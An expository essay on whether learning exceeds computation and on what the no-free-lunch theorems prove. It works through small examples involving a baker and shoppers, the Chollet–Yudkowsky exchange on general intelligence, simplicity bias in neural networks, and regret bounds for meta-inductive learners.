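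Edmonds and Gershenson's example shows a feature that learning often shares with computation in the limit. A learner that can keep revising its answers forever can decide more questions than a computation that must halt, but not every question. Putnam proved that this kind of trial and error can decide exactly those questions that an ordinary program could decide if it could look up the answer to any halting question. It cannot decide, for every program, whether the program halts on all inputs.

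### Two standards of success

The table-filling learner is itself a program, about ten lines long, that a laptop could run. It seems to do something no Turing machine can only because Edmonds and Gershenson hold the two to different standards. The learner succeeds if its table is eventually correct, while the Turing machine must also halt, which signals that the table is finished. If neither has to halt, a Turing machine can do the job, because the learner is one, and if both have to halt, neither can. The proof therefore separates computation that halts from computation that never halts, not computation from learning.

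Edmonds and Gershenson expect "formalists" to complain about their distinction between learning and computation, and reply that the difference is "at the crux of the matter". In their view, a computation is a formally defined function, and a Turing machine is only a way of saying which functions are computable. The function is the result of a process, whereas learning is the continuing process itself. They suspect that people confuse the two because the word "computer" refers to a physical object that can do both. They accept that each intermediate state of a process could be the result of a computation, but say it would be a different computation from the complete one.

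One can require that a computation halt, but whether a process halts has little to do with whether it learns. This requirement would also exclude a program that prints the digits of pi forever, which learns nothing. Learning can also end. The stranger in the two towns can tell from her first payment which town she is in, and a program in her place could report the answer and halt.

Edmonds and Gershenson use a broader notion of computation earlier in the same paper. They count a physical process as meaningfully a computation if a computable function can predict its outputs from its inputs, at least step by step. Their learner easily passes that test. They later describe learning as a change that nobody has defined beforehand, and say that a Turing machine cannot implement such a change. But once someone has chosen n, the program determines every change their learner will make to its table,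 even if nobody can foresee which change will be the last.

Perhaps Edmonds and Gershenson care about the contrast between designing a machine and letting it learn. An engineer would have no mechanical method for producing a finished table for whatever n a customer named, but could easily deliver the learner. Edmonds and Gershenson could fairly say that nobody designed the entries it then fills in. Even so, the customer would have a machine that somebody designed and that learns after delivery.

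### Information from outside

Under the third condition of the definition, the learner receives information from its target. Here the target is the behaviour of the first n programs, and the learner gets that information by running the programs itself. A computer connected to nothing but a power supply could fill in the table. The proof therefore cannot show that a learner needs an environment, let alone the years in a human culture that Edmonds and Gershenson think the long Turing test requires.

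Computer scientists who study interaction have a better argument for the importance of surroundings. Suppose the baker tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to open, and then puts up a sign. If he did this forever, almost certainly no program could print the record of his mornings without input, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. Yet a very simple program could produce the same record by copying the sign each morning, since everything uncomputable in its output comes from the baker.

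Peter Wegner, a computer scientist, argued that Turing machines do not capture everything that computers do, because interaction is an important part of computing. *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, quotes him as accepting that Turing machines express the behaviour of algorithms but denying that algorithms "precisely capture what can be computed".

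A classical Turing machine has its entire input before it starts, and it carries nothing over from one run to the next. A personal computer keeps its data for years, receives more while it is running, and changes whenever its owner upgrades it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann model such a computer as an interactive Turing machine with advice. The machine reads and writes symbols indefinitely, and at time t it may consult a string, called the advice, that represents any upgrade made at that time. The string may depend on t but not on what the machine has read, and its length may grow no faster than some fixed power of t. The advice need not be computable.

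Such advice can be very powerful. In one of their proofs, the advice for each program length is the slowest program of that length that accepts its own code as input. To check whether another program of the same length accepts its own code, the machine runs the two programs side by side, each on its own code. If the slowest program finishes first, the other will never accept. In the small halting table, the corresponding advice would be "program 2 on input 0". That run halts after 1,000 steps, and any run still going then will never halt.

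Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann deny that their results enable people to solve particular undecidable problems. An observer can record a computer's upgrades only after they happen, and so can model its history only in retrospect. They also point out that if the machine has a limited lifespan, an ordinary Turing machine could carry out its whole computation. The extra power therefore belongs to an idealised machine that runs and receives upgrades forever.

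Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, object that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one, so his argument mostly addresses a different question. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, criticize this literature for concentrating on whether interactive and classical models are formally equivalent, which is a separate question from what mechanisms allow a machine to interact.

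Edmonds and Gershenson could use the work on interaction to argue that a sealed machine lacks something an open one has. It would not help them show that this something is learning, because the program that copies the baker's sign interacts with him every day and learns nothing. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann even apply their model to a society of agents that learn, move about and die. They assume each agent behaves as an interactive algorithm, and they put unpredictable events such as births and deaths into the advice.

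### One program, run again each round

An agent can adapt to its surroundings without a program that runs forever. Every history is finite, so if the agent's policy is computable, a program can read the history so far, compute the next action and halt. In the next round, the same program runs again on a history one round longer.

Before each turn, the program would reread all the earlier rounds. Over 100 rounds in one of the two towns, the number it reads would rise from 0 before the first turn to 99 before the last, for a total of 4,950. This is wasteful, but the program would make the same turns as the stranger. A halting computation would produce each turn, so this kind of learning needs nothing beyond computation, even in Edmonds and Gershenson's strict sense.

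Edmonds and Gershenson's own definition of a learner can work in the same way. In a footnote, they describe a Turing machine that takes the present model and new information as input and outputs the updated model. Each round of learning is then a halting computation, and only the series of rounds is endless.

A policy fixed at the start can allow for changes that its designer never imagined, because it covers every sequence of observations and rewards the agent could receive. The stranger's rule, for example, would still specify where she should turn if the town stopped rewarding left turns and started rewarding right ones. A single policy might not cover what happens if somebody gave the agent a new sense or rewrote its program, but these changes are upgrades, which van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model allows for.

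Learning has a universal form in much the same sense as computation does, because every learner can be described by its behaviour as a policy, and a universal machine can run every computable policy. Some of those policies learn quickly, while others always turn left regardless of reward. Being able to run every policy does not make any one of them the best, and for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it always gets wrong. Edmonds and Gershenson rely on the no-free-lunch theorems to show that no learner is best.

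## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Edmonds and Gershenson claim that no learner is best, and they base this claim on a paper about supervised learning. In supervised learning, a learner gets inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of other inputs. For instance, it might get a thousand photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and then have to label new ones. The target function is the rule that gives the correct label for every input.

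David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners by their errors on inputs that were not among the examples. If every possible target function counts equally, all learners have the same expected error on these unseen inputs. In symbols, for any two learners A and B,

Σ_f P(c | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(c | f, m, B).

The sum runs over all target functions f, m is the number of examples, and P(c | f, m, A) is the probability that learner A has error c on the unseen inputs when the target is f. The equation holds for every c, so one learner is also as likely as another to do very well or very badly, averaged over all targets.

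### Three days at the baker's

A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the newcomer sees whether the baker opens on Monday and Tuesday afternoons and has to predict Wednesday afternoon. There are eight target functions, each assigning 1 (open) or 0 (shut) to each of the three afternoons. One learner predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, another predicts the opposite of Tuesday, and a third always predicts that the baker will open.

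| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Same as Tuesday | Opposite of Tuesday | Always open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | right |
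| | | **Total right** | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The rows form four pairs that agree on Monday and Tuesday but differ on Wednesday. A learner has seen the same thing in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same prediction in both and is right in exactly one. It is therefore right in four of the eight rows. This holds for all 16 possible rules (a rule chooses one of two predictions for each of the four things the learner might have seen). A learner that tosses a coin is also right in four rows on average.

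The same pairing works for any number of days. If the baker has opened 99 days in a row, there is still one target function in which he opens on the hundredth day and one in which he doesn't. A uniform average gives them equal weight, so the first 99 days don't help predict the hundredth.

The result depends on testing learners only on unseen inputs. If the test also included Monday and Tuesday, a learner that remembered those days would average 2.5 right answers out of 3, while one that ignored them would average 1.5. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, regards error on unseen inputs as a tool for separating generalisation from memory, without calling it the right or wrong measure of performance.

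The theorem also depends on how mistakes are scored. It holds when every wrong answer is equally bad, but Wolpert (1995) noted that it fails for some other scores, such as squared error. Suppose the newcomer must predict whether the shop will have 0, 1 or 2 customers. If she always guesses 1, her average squared error over the three possibilities is 2/3, but if she always guesses 0, it is 5/3. Guessing 1 is better, though neither guess uses anything learned from experience.

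### Learners that choose between learners

Edmonds and Gershenson say that a learner cannot escape the theorem by learning how to learn. They are right, because any fixed procedure that uses the examples to choose a learner is itself a learner.

The usual procedure of this kind is cross-validation, which holds back some of the examples, checks which of several learners predicts them best, and uses that learner. Suppose the newcomer can't decide whether to predict the same as the day before or the opposite. On Tuesday evening, she checks which rule would have predicted Tuesday correctly from Monday, and she uses that rule for Wednesday. If the baker opened on both days, she expects him to open again. If he opened on Monday and shut on Tuesday, the "opposite" rule was right, so she also expects him to open on Wednesday. She always ends up predicting that Wednesday will match Monday, which is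 right in four of the eight cases.

She could instead adopt the rule that failed on Tuesday, a procedure Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation. She would then always predict the opposite of Monday and again be right in four cases.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares cross-validation to the scientific method, since scientists also prefer theories that have correctly predicted new results. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would rather use anti-cross-validation. But preferring cross-validation assumes some relation between the available learners and the targets they are likely to face, and he says nobody has stated that assumption formally.

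### Unequal weights

If some target functions are more probable than others, learners can differ in average performance. A learner's chance of success is the average of its chances of being right on each target function, weighted by that function's probability. Wolpert describes this weighted average as a measure of how well the learner is aligned with the problems it faces.

For example, suppose each of the four functions in which Wednesday is the same as Tuesday has probability 3/16, and each of the other four has probability 1/16. The "same" learner is then right with probability 3/4 and the "opposite" learner with probability 1/4. The learner that always predicts "open" is right with probability 1/2. Swapping the probabilities 3/16 and 1/16 would make the "opposite" learner more accurate than the "same" learner.

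Wolpert proved that the learners again perform equally well when their results are averaged uniformly over all possible weightings of the functions. He considers this the main message of the theorems. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the world is uniform. But knowing that the world is not uniform gives no reason to prefer one learner to another unless one also knows something about which functions are more probable.

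### Searching for a cheap loaf

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a similar theorem for search. A search algorithm evaluates one input at a time and uses the results so far to choose the next. An engineer might use one to find a wing shape with low drag.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem as follows. For any two algorithms a and b,

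Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

Here Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a finds in its first m trials on function f, and c is any way of scoring such a list. The term δ is 1 if the score is k and 0 otherwise, so each side is the number of functions on which its algorithm scores k.

Suppose a town has three bakers, A, B and C, each of whom charges either 1 or 2 pounds for a loaf, so there are eight possible price lists. One shopper visits A, then B, then C. Another starts at B, then goes to C if B charges 1 pound and to A if B charges 2. Each shopper finds a 1-pound loaf within two visits on six of the eight lists. Whichever baker a shopper visits first charges 1 pound on half the lists, and the next baker charges 1 pound on half of the remaining lists. The shopper therefore fails only on the quarter of the lists where both bakers charge 2 pounds.

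Hill climbing is a search method that looks at nearby inputs and moves to the one with the highest value. The theorem implies that, averaged over all functions, hill climbing is no better at finding a maximum than a method that always moves to the one with the lowest value.

The theorem requires finite sets of inputs and values, and it has three other important conditions:

- The algorithm never tries the same input twice, or at least repeats don't count as trials. If every visit counted, a shopper who went to A twice would find a cheap loaf within two visits on only four lists. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) discusses how revisiting breaks the equality.
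- The score depends only on the values found.
- Computing time doesn't count, so an algorithm that thinks for an hour before each trial gets the same score as one that finds the same values at once.

Because of its condition on repeats, the theorem doesn't contradict the example of the two towns, where a stranger who learned from her payments did far better on average than one who ignored them. She did better by repeating the turn that paid. On her first turn, when she had nothing to repeat, no policy did better than any other. Agents that can repeat their actions need a separate theorem.

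### Which sets of problems give the result

The 1997 theorem averages over all functions, but the same equality holds for some smaller sets. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all non-repeating search algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in it among the inputs always produces a function that is also in the set.

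The three price lists with exactly one cheap baker form a closed set, since shuffling the prices only changes which baker is cheap. Every shopper who never repeats a visit finds the cheap loaf within two visits on two of the three lists. Removing the list on which C is cheap leaves a set that is not closed. On that set, a shopper who visits A and B first always succeeds within two visits, while one who visits C and then A succeeds on only one of the two lists.

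Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derived a formula for counting them. With three bakers and two prices, there are 255 non-empty sets of price lists, and 15 of them are closed. With four bakers, only 31 of 65,535 are closed, and with eight bakers the share is about 4 × 10^-75.

We can't conclude much from this count alone, because nobody draws a set of problems at random from all possible sets. The problems people care about might form one of the rare closed sets. Igel and Toussaint recognise this, and add an argument about structure. Suppose the bakers stand in a row, prices can be 1, 2 or 3 pounds, and neighbours never differ by more than 1 pound. The list 1, 2, 3 is possible, but if the last two bakers swap prices, the list becomes 1, 3, 2, which breaks the rule, so the set of allowed lists is not closed. The same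 reasoning applies to any problem in which nearby inputs cannot have values as far apart as the highest and lowest values in the set.

When a set isn't closed, some algorithms perform differently on some measure, but the difference may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show which algorithm is better. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". They also extended the condition to functions that are not equally likely. All algorithms then perform equally if and only if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability.

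Closure under permutation is the condition for the no-free-lunch result in search, but it isn't enough for the result in prediction. The set containing only 000 and 111, the two weeks in which the baker does the same thing every day, is closed because shuffling the days changes neither week. Every search algorithm therefore finds the same values in it. But the learner that predicts the same as Tuesday is right in both weeks, and the learner that predicts the opposite is wrong in both.

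### An exception for self-play

In 2005, Wolpert and Macready found an exception to the theorems for some problems in which candidates play against each other and the algorithm must choose a champion. On these problems, some algorithms perform better than others even when their performance is averaged over all possibilities.

For example, suppose a coach has to choose between two players, Ann and Bea, and wants the one he picks to beat both of two opponents. Each of the four possible games is a win or a loss, so there are 16 possible sets of results. The coach can watch only Ann's game against the first opponent. If he picks Ann when she wins and Bea when Ann loses, his pick beats both opponents in 6 of the 16 cases. If he does the reverse, his pick beats both in only 2. The first rule does better because the game he watched counts toward Ann's record, and if she lost it, she can't beat both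 opponents.

### "No learning algorithm is better than any other"

Edmonds and Gershenson summarise the theorems in these words, although they add that this is true in "an ultimate, abstract sense". Taken literally, the summary is false for many particular sets of problems. For example, if the baker always does on Wednesday what he did on Tuesday, only four of the eight functions are possible. The "same" learner is right on all four, and the "opposite" learner on none.

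Edmonds and Gershenson go on to discuss how to find a better learning algorithm, so they evidently don't mean the sentence literally. Their conclusion that there is no universally best learner is weaker, and it does follow from Wolpert's theorem. Suppose some learner did at least as well as every other on every target function. Its average would be the same as theirs, so it could never do better than any of them, and all learners would tie on every function. The table shows that they don't. So for every learner, another learner does better on some target function.

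*Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, objects to citing Wolpert for the claim that one model can't be the best at everything. It says the theorem roughly means that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. This is closer to what Wolpert proved. The claim about one model is weaker but still true, and the first two rows of the table are enough to show it without a theorem. After two days on which the baker was shut, any definite prediction for Wednesday is wrong in one of those rows, where the opposite prediction would be right. A learner that tosses a coin is right only half the time in each row, so it does worse than the correct definite prediction for that row.

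The theorems also don't imply that a broad learner must lose to a specialist on every task. The "same" learner does as well as one that always predicts "open" in the week when the baker is always open, and as well as one that always predicts "shut" in the week when he is always shut. It does worse than the "open" specialist when the baker shuts on Tuesday and reopens on Wednesday, and worse than the "shut" specialist when he opens on Tuesday and shuts on Wednesday. If such weeks never occur, this doesn't matter to the newcomer. Edmonds suggested in 2008 that a method might become less efficient as its domain gets wider. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from these theorems.

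The theorems also don't show that learning is impossible. When all target functions are equally likely, the examples contain no information about unseen inputs, and no learner can predict the baker's afternoons better than chance. But when some functions are more likely than others, a learner can do much better. In search, algorithms that perform equally on average may all perform well. If n of the N inputs are good and every arrangement of them is equally likely, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives an average of (N + 1)/(n + 1) trials for a non-repeating algorithm to find a good input. In a city with 99 bakers, nine of whom are cheap, a shopper who never visits the same baker twice needs ten visits on average to find a cheap one, whatever route she takes.

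Edmonds and Gershenson claim more than the theorems prove when they say that a better learner needs prior knowledge of a class of situations that leaves out some of the possible ones. With weights of 3/16 and 1/16, every situation remains possible, yet the "same" learner is right three times out of four. The newcomer needs to know the baker's habits to justify choosing that rule, but it would be right just as often if she had chosen it on a whim.

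## Whether the no-free-lunch theorems apply to the actual world

If every target function is equally likely, a learner that has studied a hundred examples predicts unseen inputs no better, on average, than one that gives the same answer every time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, recall that Rao and colleagues objected to this averaging in 1995, pointing out that a uniform distribution describes a random universe "in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, all learners perform equally well in such a universe.

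The objection exposes a tension in Edmonds and Gershenson's argument that Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not discuss. Their claim that intelligence requires learning assumes that learning helps, but the theorem they cite is about a uniform average under which learning is useless. If learning does help in our world, the uniform average doesn't describe our world, and the theorem gives no reason to think that all learners do equally well here.

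The stranger in the two towns gained by learning because each town kept rewarding the same turn. If the towns had tossed a coin in every round to decide which turn to reward, she would have learned nothing useful from her earlier rewards.

Learners also perform equally well on average under some non-uniform weightings, but these weightings must have a similar symmetry, so they are just as unfavorable to learning. Wolpert also averages over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this raises the same question again, since nobody has explained why all weightings should count equally. Wolpert had said that anyone who uses a learning method must show that the world suits it, but they think he must justify the uniform average. If the average is only a mathematical tool, as Wolpert maintains, it does not by itself show how learners compare in the actual world.

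Edmonds and Gershenson can repair the argument by dropping the claim about average performance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the weaker claim that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. They cite Gordon Belot's results on predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. For each computable learner of the kinds he considers, Belot finds another that does well wherever the first one does and in other situations too, so some learners are better than others, but none is best.

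Learning can be useful in a set of environments even if no learner is best across the whole set. Suppose the baker has only four possible habits: he opens every afternoon, never, on alternate afternoons starting Monday, or on alternate afternoons starting Tuesday. Anyone who watches him on Monday and Tuesday can predict every later afternoon, whereas someone who always guesses "open" is right only half the time on average. But on Monday evening, the newcomer has to guess about Tuesday. If she expects Tuesday to match Monday, she is right under two of the habits, and a learner who expects the opposite is right under the other two.

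Both premises are true of this small set, so they don't contradict each other. A learner loses only one afternoon to the trade-off here, though. How much a broad learner loses to its rivals in the actual world depends on what the world is like, and the theorems don't settle that.

### The octopus and the Moon

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In an intelligence explosion, a machine slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and so on until they left humans far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that this could happen, replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

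Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. He inferred that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, we can understand it only in relation to a specific problem. He also made an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days, or even learn to use its eight limbs. A human brain comes with expectations about hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that turns. A baby needs these expectations to begin to control its own body, but they would be wrong for an octopus.

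He added that children who grow up in the wild, away from other people, never fully acquire language or human behaviour. On his view, intelligence belongs to a larger system of brain, body and culture, and no one could make a brain arbitrarily intelligent in isolation. Edmonds and Gershenson say something similar about culture. His view could be true even in a perfectly orderly universe, so the fact that the universe is orderly doesn't refute it.

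Yudkowsky began with the theorem. He imagined a predictor that gives every toss of a coin a 73 percent chance of landing heads. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a chance of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The rule's first estimate of the chance of heads is 50 percent. If 73 of the first 100 tosses land heads, its estimate becomes 74/102, or about 72.5 percent, close to the specialist's 73. If only 7 land heads, its estimate becomes about 8 percent, while the specialist's stays at 73. The rule does slightly worse than the specialist on the specialist's own coin, mostly in the early tosses, and far better on many others.

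Laplace's rule uses only the counts of heads and tails, so it can't detect that they are alternating. People can, and Yudkowsky thinks this makes them more general predictors than the rule, which is more general than the specialist. He thinks this ranking matters a great deal in our universe, where a million heads in a row make another head more likely. It would not matter in a universe where every sequence was equally likely.

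Yudkowsky's best example is that people can work on the Moon, although nothing in human evolution prepared them for it. Electrons have the same charge there as on Earth, and past experience still helps predict the future. An octopus couldn't do the same, because the problem it solves is narrower. He accepts that people would be helpless in a universe where each electron's charge was unrelated to the last one's, so he doesn't claim that humans are absolutely general. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, makes the same point about machines, which need to perform well in only one universe.

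Yudkowsky answers the octopus example by arguing that a bias can be either a limit or a starting point. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the specialist, whose estimate of the chance of heads is always 73 percent. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73 percent but changes with new evidence. After 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, the rule's estimate would fall to about 13 percent, and after 10,000 tosses to a little under 8. He also expects that people at a console could learn to operate an octopus-shaped robot, since they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

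He replies to the example of children raised in the wild that human children have nearly always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for development to work without company. This leaves open how much of intelligence is stored in the culture, and whether an engineer could build it in. He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days without any human games and surpassed the best players. That example is less persuasive about culture, because a program can generate as much practice as it needs from the rules of Go, and a society is much harder to simulate.

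Yudkowsky is right that the theorem gives little support to Chollet's case. Chollet's claim about specialisation needs evidence about how much the problems in our universe have in common. The fact that the universe is not random is only a start, because, as Wolpert pointed out, choosing a learner requires knowing how it is not random.

### Real data and simple patterns

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that data from very different fields tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns, whatever field they were designed for.

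Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data at random, the same method compressed it only to 837 megabytes. For recordings of speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. A text collection as large as the original reviews, if drawn uniformly at random, would have a chance of less than 1 in 10 to the power of a billion of compressing as well as they did.

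They also proved their own version of a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that a classifier can learn to predict labels well only if the labels can be compressed. Suppose a million labels, each "cat" or "dog", come from coin tosses, so that recording them takes a million bits. A classifier that predicted them well would allow a shorter record, consisting of the classifier and a list of corrections. But random labels almost certainly cannot be recorded in much less than a million bits. If the classifier's program is 10,000 bits long, the corrections must therefore take at least about 990,000 bits, only 1 percent less than the labels themselves, so the classifier does hardly better than guessing.

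To see whether networks have a general preference for simplicity, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel per column. They then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The design of such networks assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which made no sense here, but the networks still predicted well on new rows. By the researchers' calculation, a preference for simple solutions accounted for most of this success.

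Language models gave more direct evidence. The researchers generated number sequences from formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and found that the probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer. In another test, versions of the smaller model GPT-2 produced 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols. A sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest block that yields it when repeated. Sequences drawn uniformly at random had an average complexity of 98.36. Sequences from trained models averaged between 46 and 61, with the lowest average from the largest model.

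Untrained models averaged about 98.0. The difference from 98.36 is too consistent to be luck, but it is small, so most of the preference in this test came from training on human text. Goldblum and colleagues tested sequences of only ten symbols and report a strong preference for simple ones even before training.

They also tested whether one learner could replace two specialists. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on small collections of pictures, while ViT, a larger one, does well on big collections. They blended the two networks' outputs, with a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet wherever it fitted the data. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classified correctly.

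| | CIFAR-10 (small) | CIFAR-100 (small) | ImageNet (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Blend of both | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The blend matched the better network on two collections and lost about three points on the third. A blend with a different large network lost nothing on the small collections and less than half a point on ImageNet. Some of these figures fit Edmonds's suggestion that breadth reduces efficiency, but the losses are small. All three collections consist of images, so the breadth tested is modest.

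Edmonds had also argued that a controller can't avoid the trade-off by choosing among many methods. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could choose the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. With more than 99 percent probability, the chosen model's error on new examples from the same source would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so a controller needs surprisingly little data. But it must build and run 100 million models, and the researchers themselves call the procedure impractical. Edmonds's objection that choosing takes resources therefore still applies to computing.

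Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for all data sets, because no one can prove a fact about real data mathematically. Popular data sets may also be more orderly than the world at large, since people collect and publish data when they hope to find a pattern in it. And a network with a bias toward simple patterns can't necessarily learn every simple pattern. Transformers, the design behind GPT, do a limited amount of computation on each input, and the researchers note that this rules out many algorithms that are short to write down.

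### Learners that need a model

Goldblum and colleagues chose a preference for simplicity and asked how well it fits the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald look at how a preference gets into a learning method. They call a learner "data-only" if it needs only examples to return a prediction rule, as the newcomer's "same as Tuesday" learner does. Other methods are "model-dependent" because the user must also supply a set of candidate rules or a prior.

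The commonest model-dependent method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. If there are F candidates and n examples, its expected error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln F / (2n)).

If a learner picks from 1,000 candidates the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 10,000 examples, its error rate on new cases will on average be within 2 percentage points of the best candidate's. This bound holds whatever the true pattern is, provided the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. Under the same conditions, the opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most mistakes, comes equally close to the worst candidate.

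Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's claim that cross-validation has no more justification than anti-cross-validation. Given the same list of learners and enough data, cross-validation performs close to the best of them and anti-cross-validation close to the worst. They regard calling the two equally justified as an aberration.

The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it is relative to the candidates. If the labels are coin tosses and there are far more possible inputs than candidates, the best candidate will be right only about half the time and the worst will do about as well, so the guarantee still holds but is useless. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction, allowing that a method can be justified relative to a model but holding that no model has an absolute justification.

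This explains how a method can be general without succeeding everywhere. A biologist and a banker can both use empirical risk minimisation, each with different candidates. But Edmonds and Gershenson are discussing whole agents, and an agent that must work alone has no user to supply the candidates. Whatever it starts with, including any procedure for inventing new candidates, is part of the agent. The whole agent is therefore a data-only learner, so the weaker claim that no data-only learner succeeds everywhere applies to it.

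### Following whatever has worked

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, thinks that one method of learning, which he calls meta-induction, can be justified without any assumption about the world. A meta-inductive learner tracks how well other methods predict and relies more on the ones that have done better. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz argued that such a learner will do nearly as well as the best available method, whatever happens.

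A simple case shows why such a guarantee is possible. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) describes a learner with a list of N methods, one of which never makes a mistake. In each round, the learner follows the majority vote, then removes every method that was wrong. Each time the majority is wrong, it removes at least half of the remaining methods, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which means at most nine if it starts with 1,000 methods.

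Copying the method with the best record so far can go badly when every method makes mistakes. Suppose a newcomer predicts each day whether the baker will open, and has two neighbours, one who always says "open" and one who always says "shut". The newcomer copies whichever neighbour has been right more often, and tosses a coin when they are level. If the baker opens on alternate days, starting with the first, the newcomer is right half the time on odd days and never on even days. After 100 days, the newcomer has made about 25 correct predictions and each neighbour has made 50.

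She can avoid this by blending the methods. Each method starts with a weight of 1, and the probability she predicts is the weighted average of their predictions. Her loss in a round is the distance between that probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and she calculates each method's loss the same way. She then multiplies each method's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss in that round and η is a small number she chose at the start.

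Let L be her total loss after T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best method. The best method's weight is now e^(−ηL*), so the weights add up to at least that much. A standard inequality, due to Wassily Hoeffding, shows that they add up to at most N e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two together gives

L ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η is √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

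L ≤ L* + √(T ln N / 2).

The extra loss, L − L*, is called regret. With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 a round, so if the best method loses 2,000 in total, the blend loses at most about 2,107. The bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one designed to mislead her.

Adding methods to the list raises the limit on regret slowly, and even a million methods raise it only to about 263. But the guarantee becomes useless if the list covers every possibility. Over 10,000 rounds there are 2^10,000 possible sequences, and a list with a method for each would certainly contain one that is always right. The bound on regret would then be about 5,900, while someone who says "50 percent" every time loses only 5,000. The guarantee does not give Edmonds and Gershenson's opponents a universally best learner, since a method that isn't on the list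 might do far better than the blend.

### Wolpert's objections

Wolpert accepts the mathematics of such guarantees but denies that they solve Hume's problem. Averaged over all target functions, a meta-inductive learner still predicts no better than chance. He explains the guarantees by distinguishing between comparing learners' averages, which are always equal, and comparing learners case by case.

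The newcomer who copies the better neighbour can serve as an example, although she doesn't have the full guarantee. The table compares her expected number of correct predictions over three days with that of the neighbour who always says "open". As before, 1 means that the baker opened.

| What the baker did | "Always open" | Copying the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
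| 110 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 000 | 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| **Average** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

She is 2.5 ahead of the neighbour in one case and never more than 1 behind, but small losses in several other cases offset that lead. Wolpert calls this kind of asymmetry a free lunch and accepts that it is real. He denies that anyone can use it to decide how to predict, at least in conventional Bayesian decision theory. Someone who thinks the eight cases equally likely expects 1.5 correct predictions from either learner, and so has no reason to prefer one.

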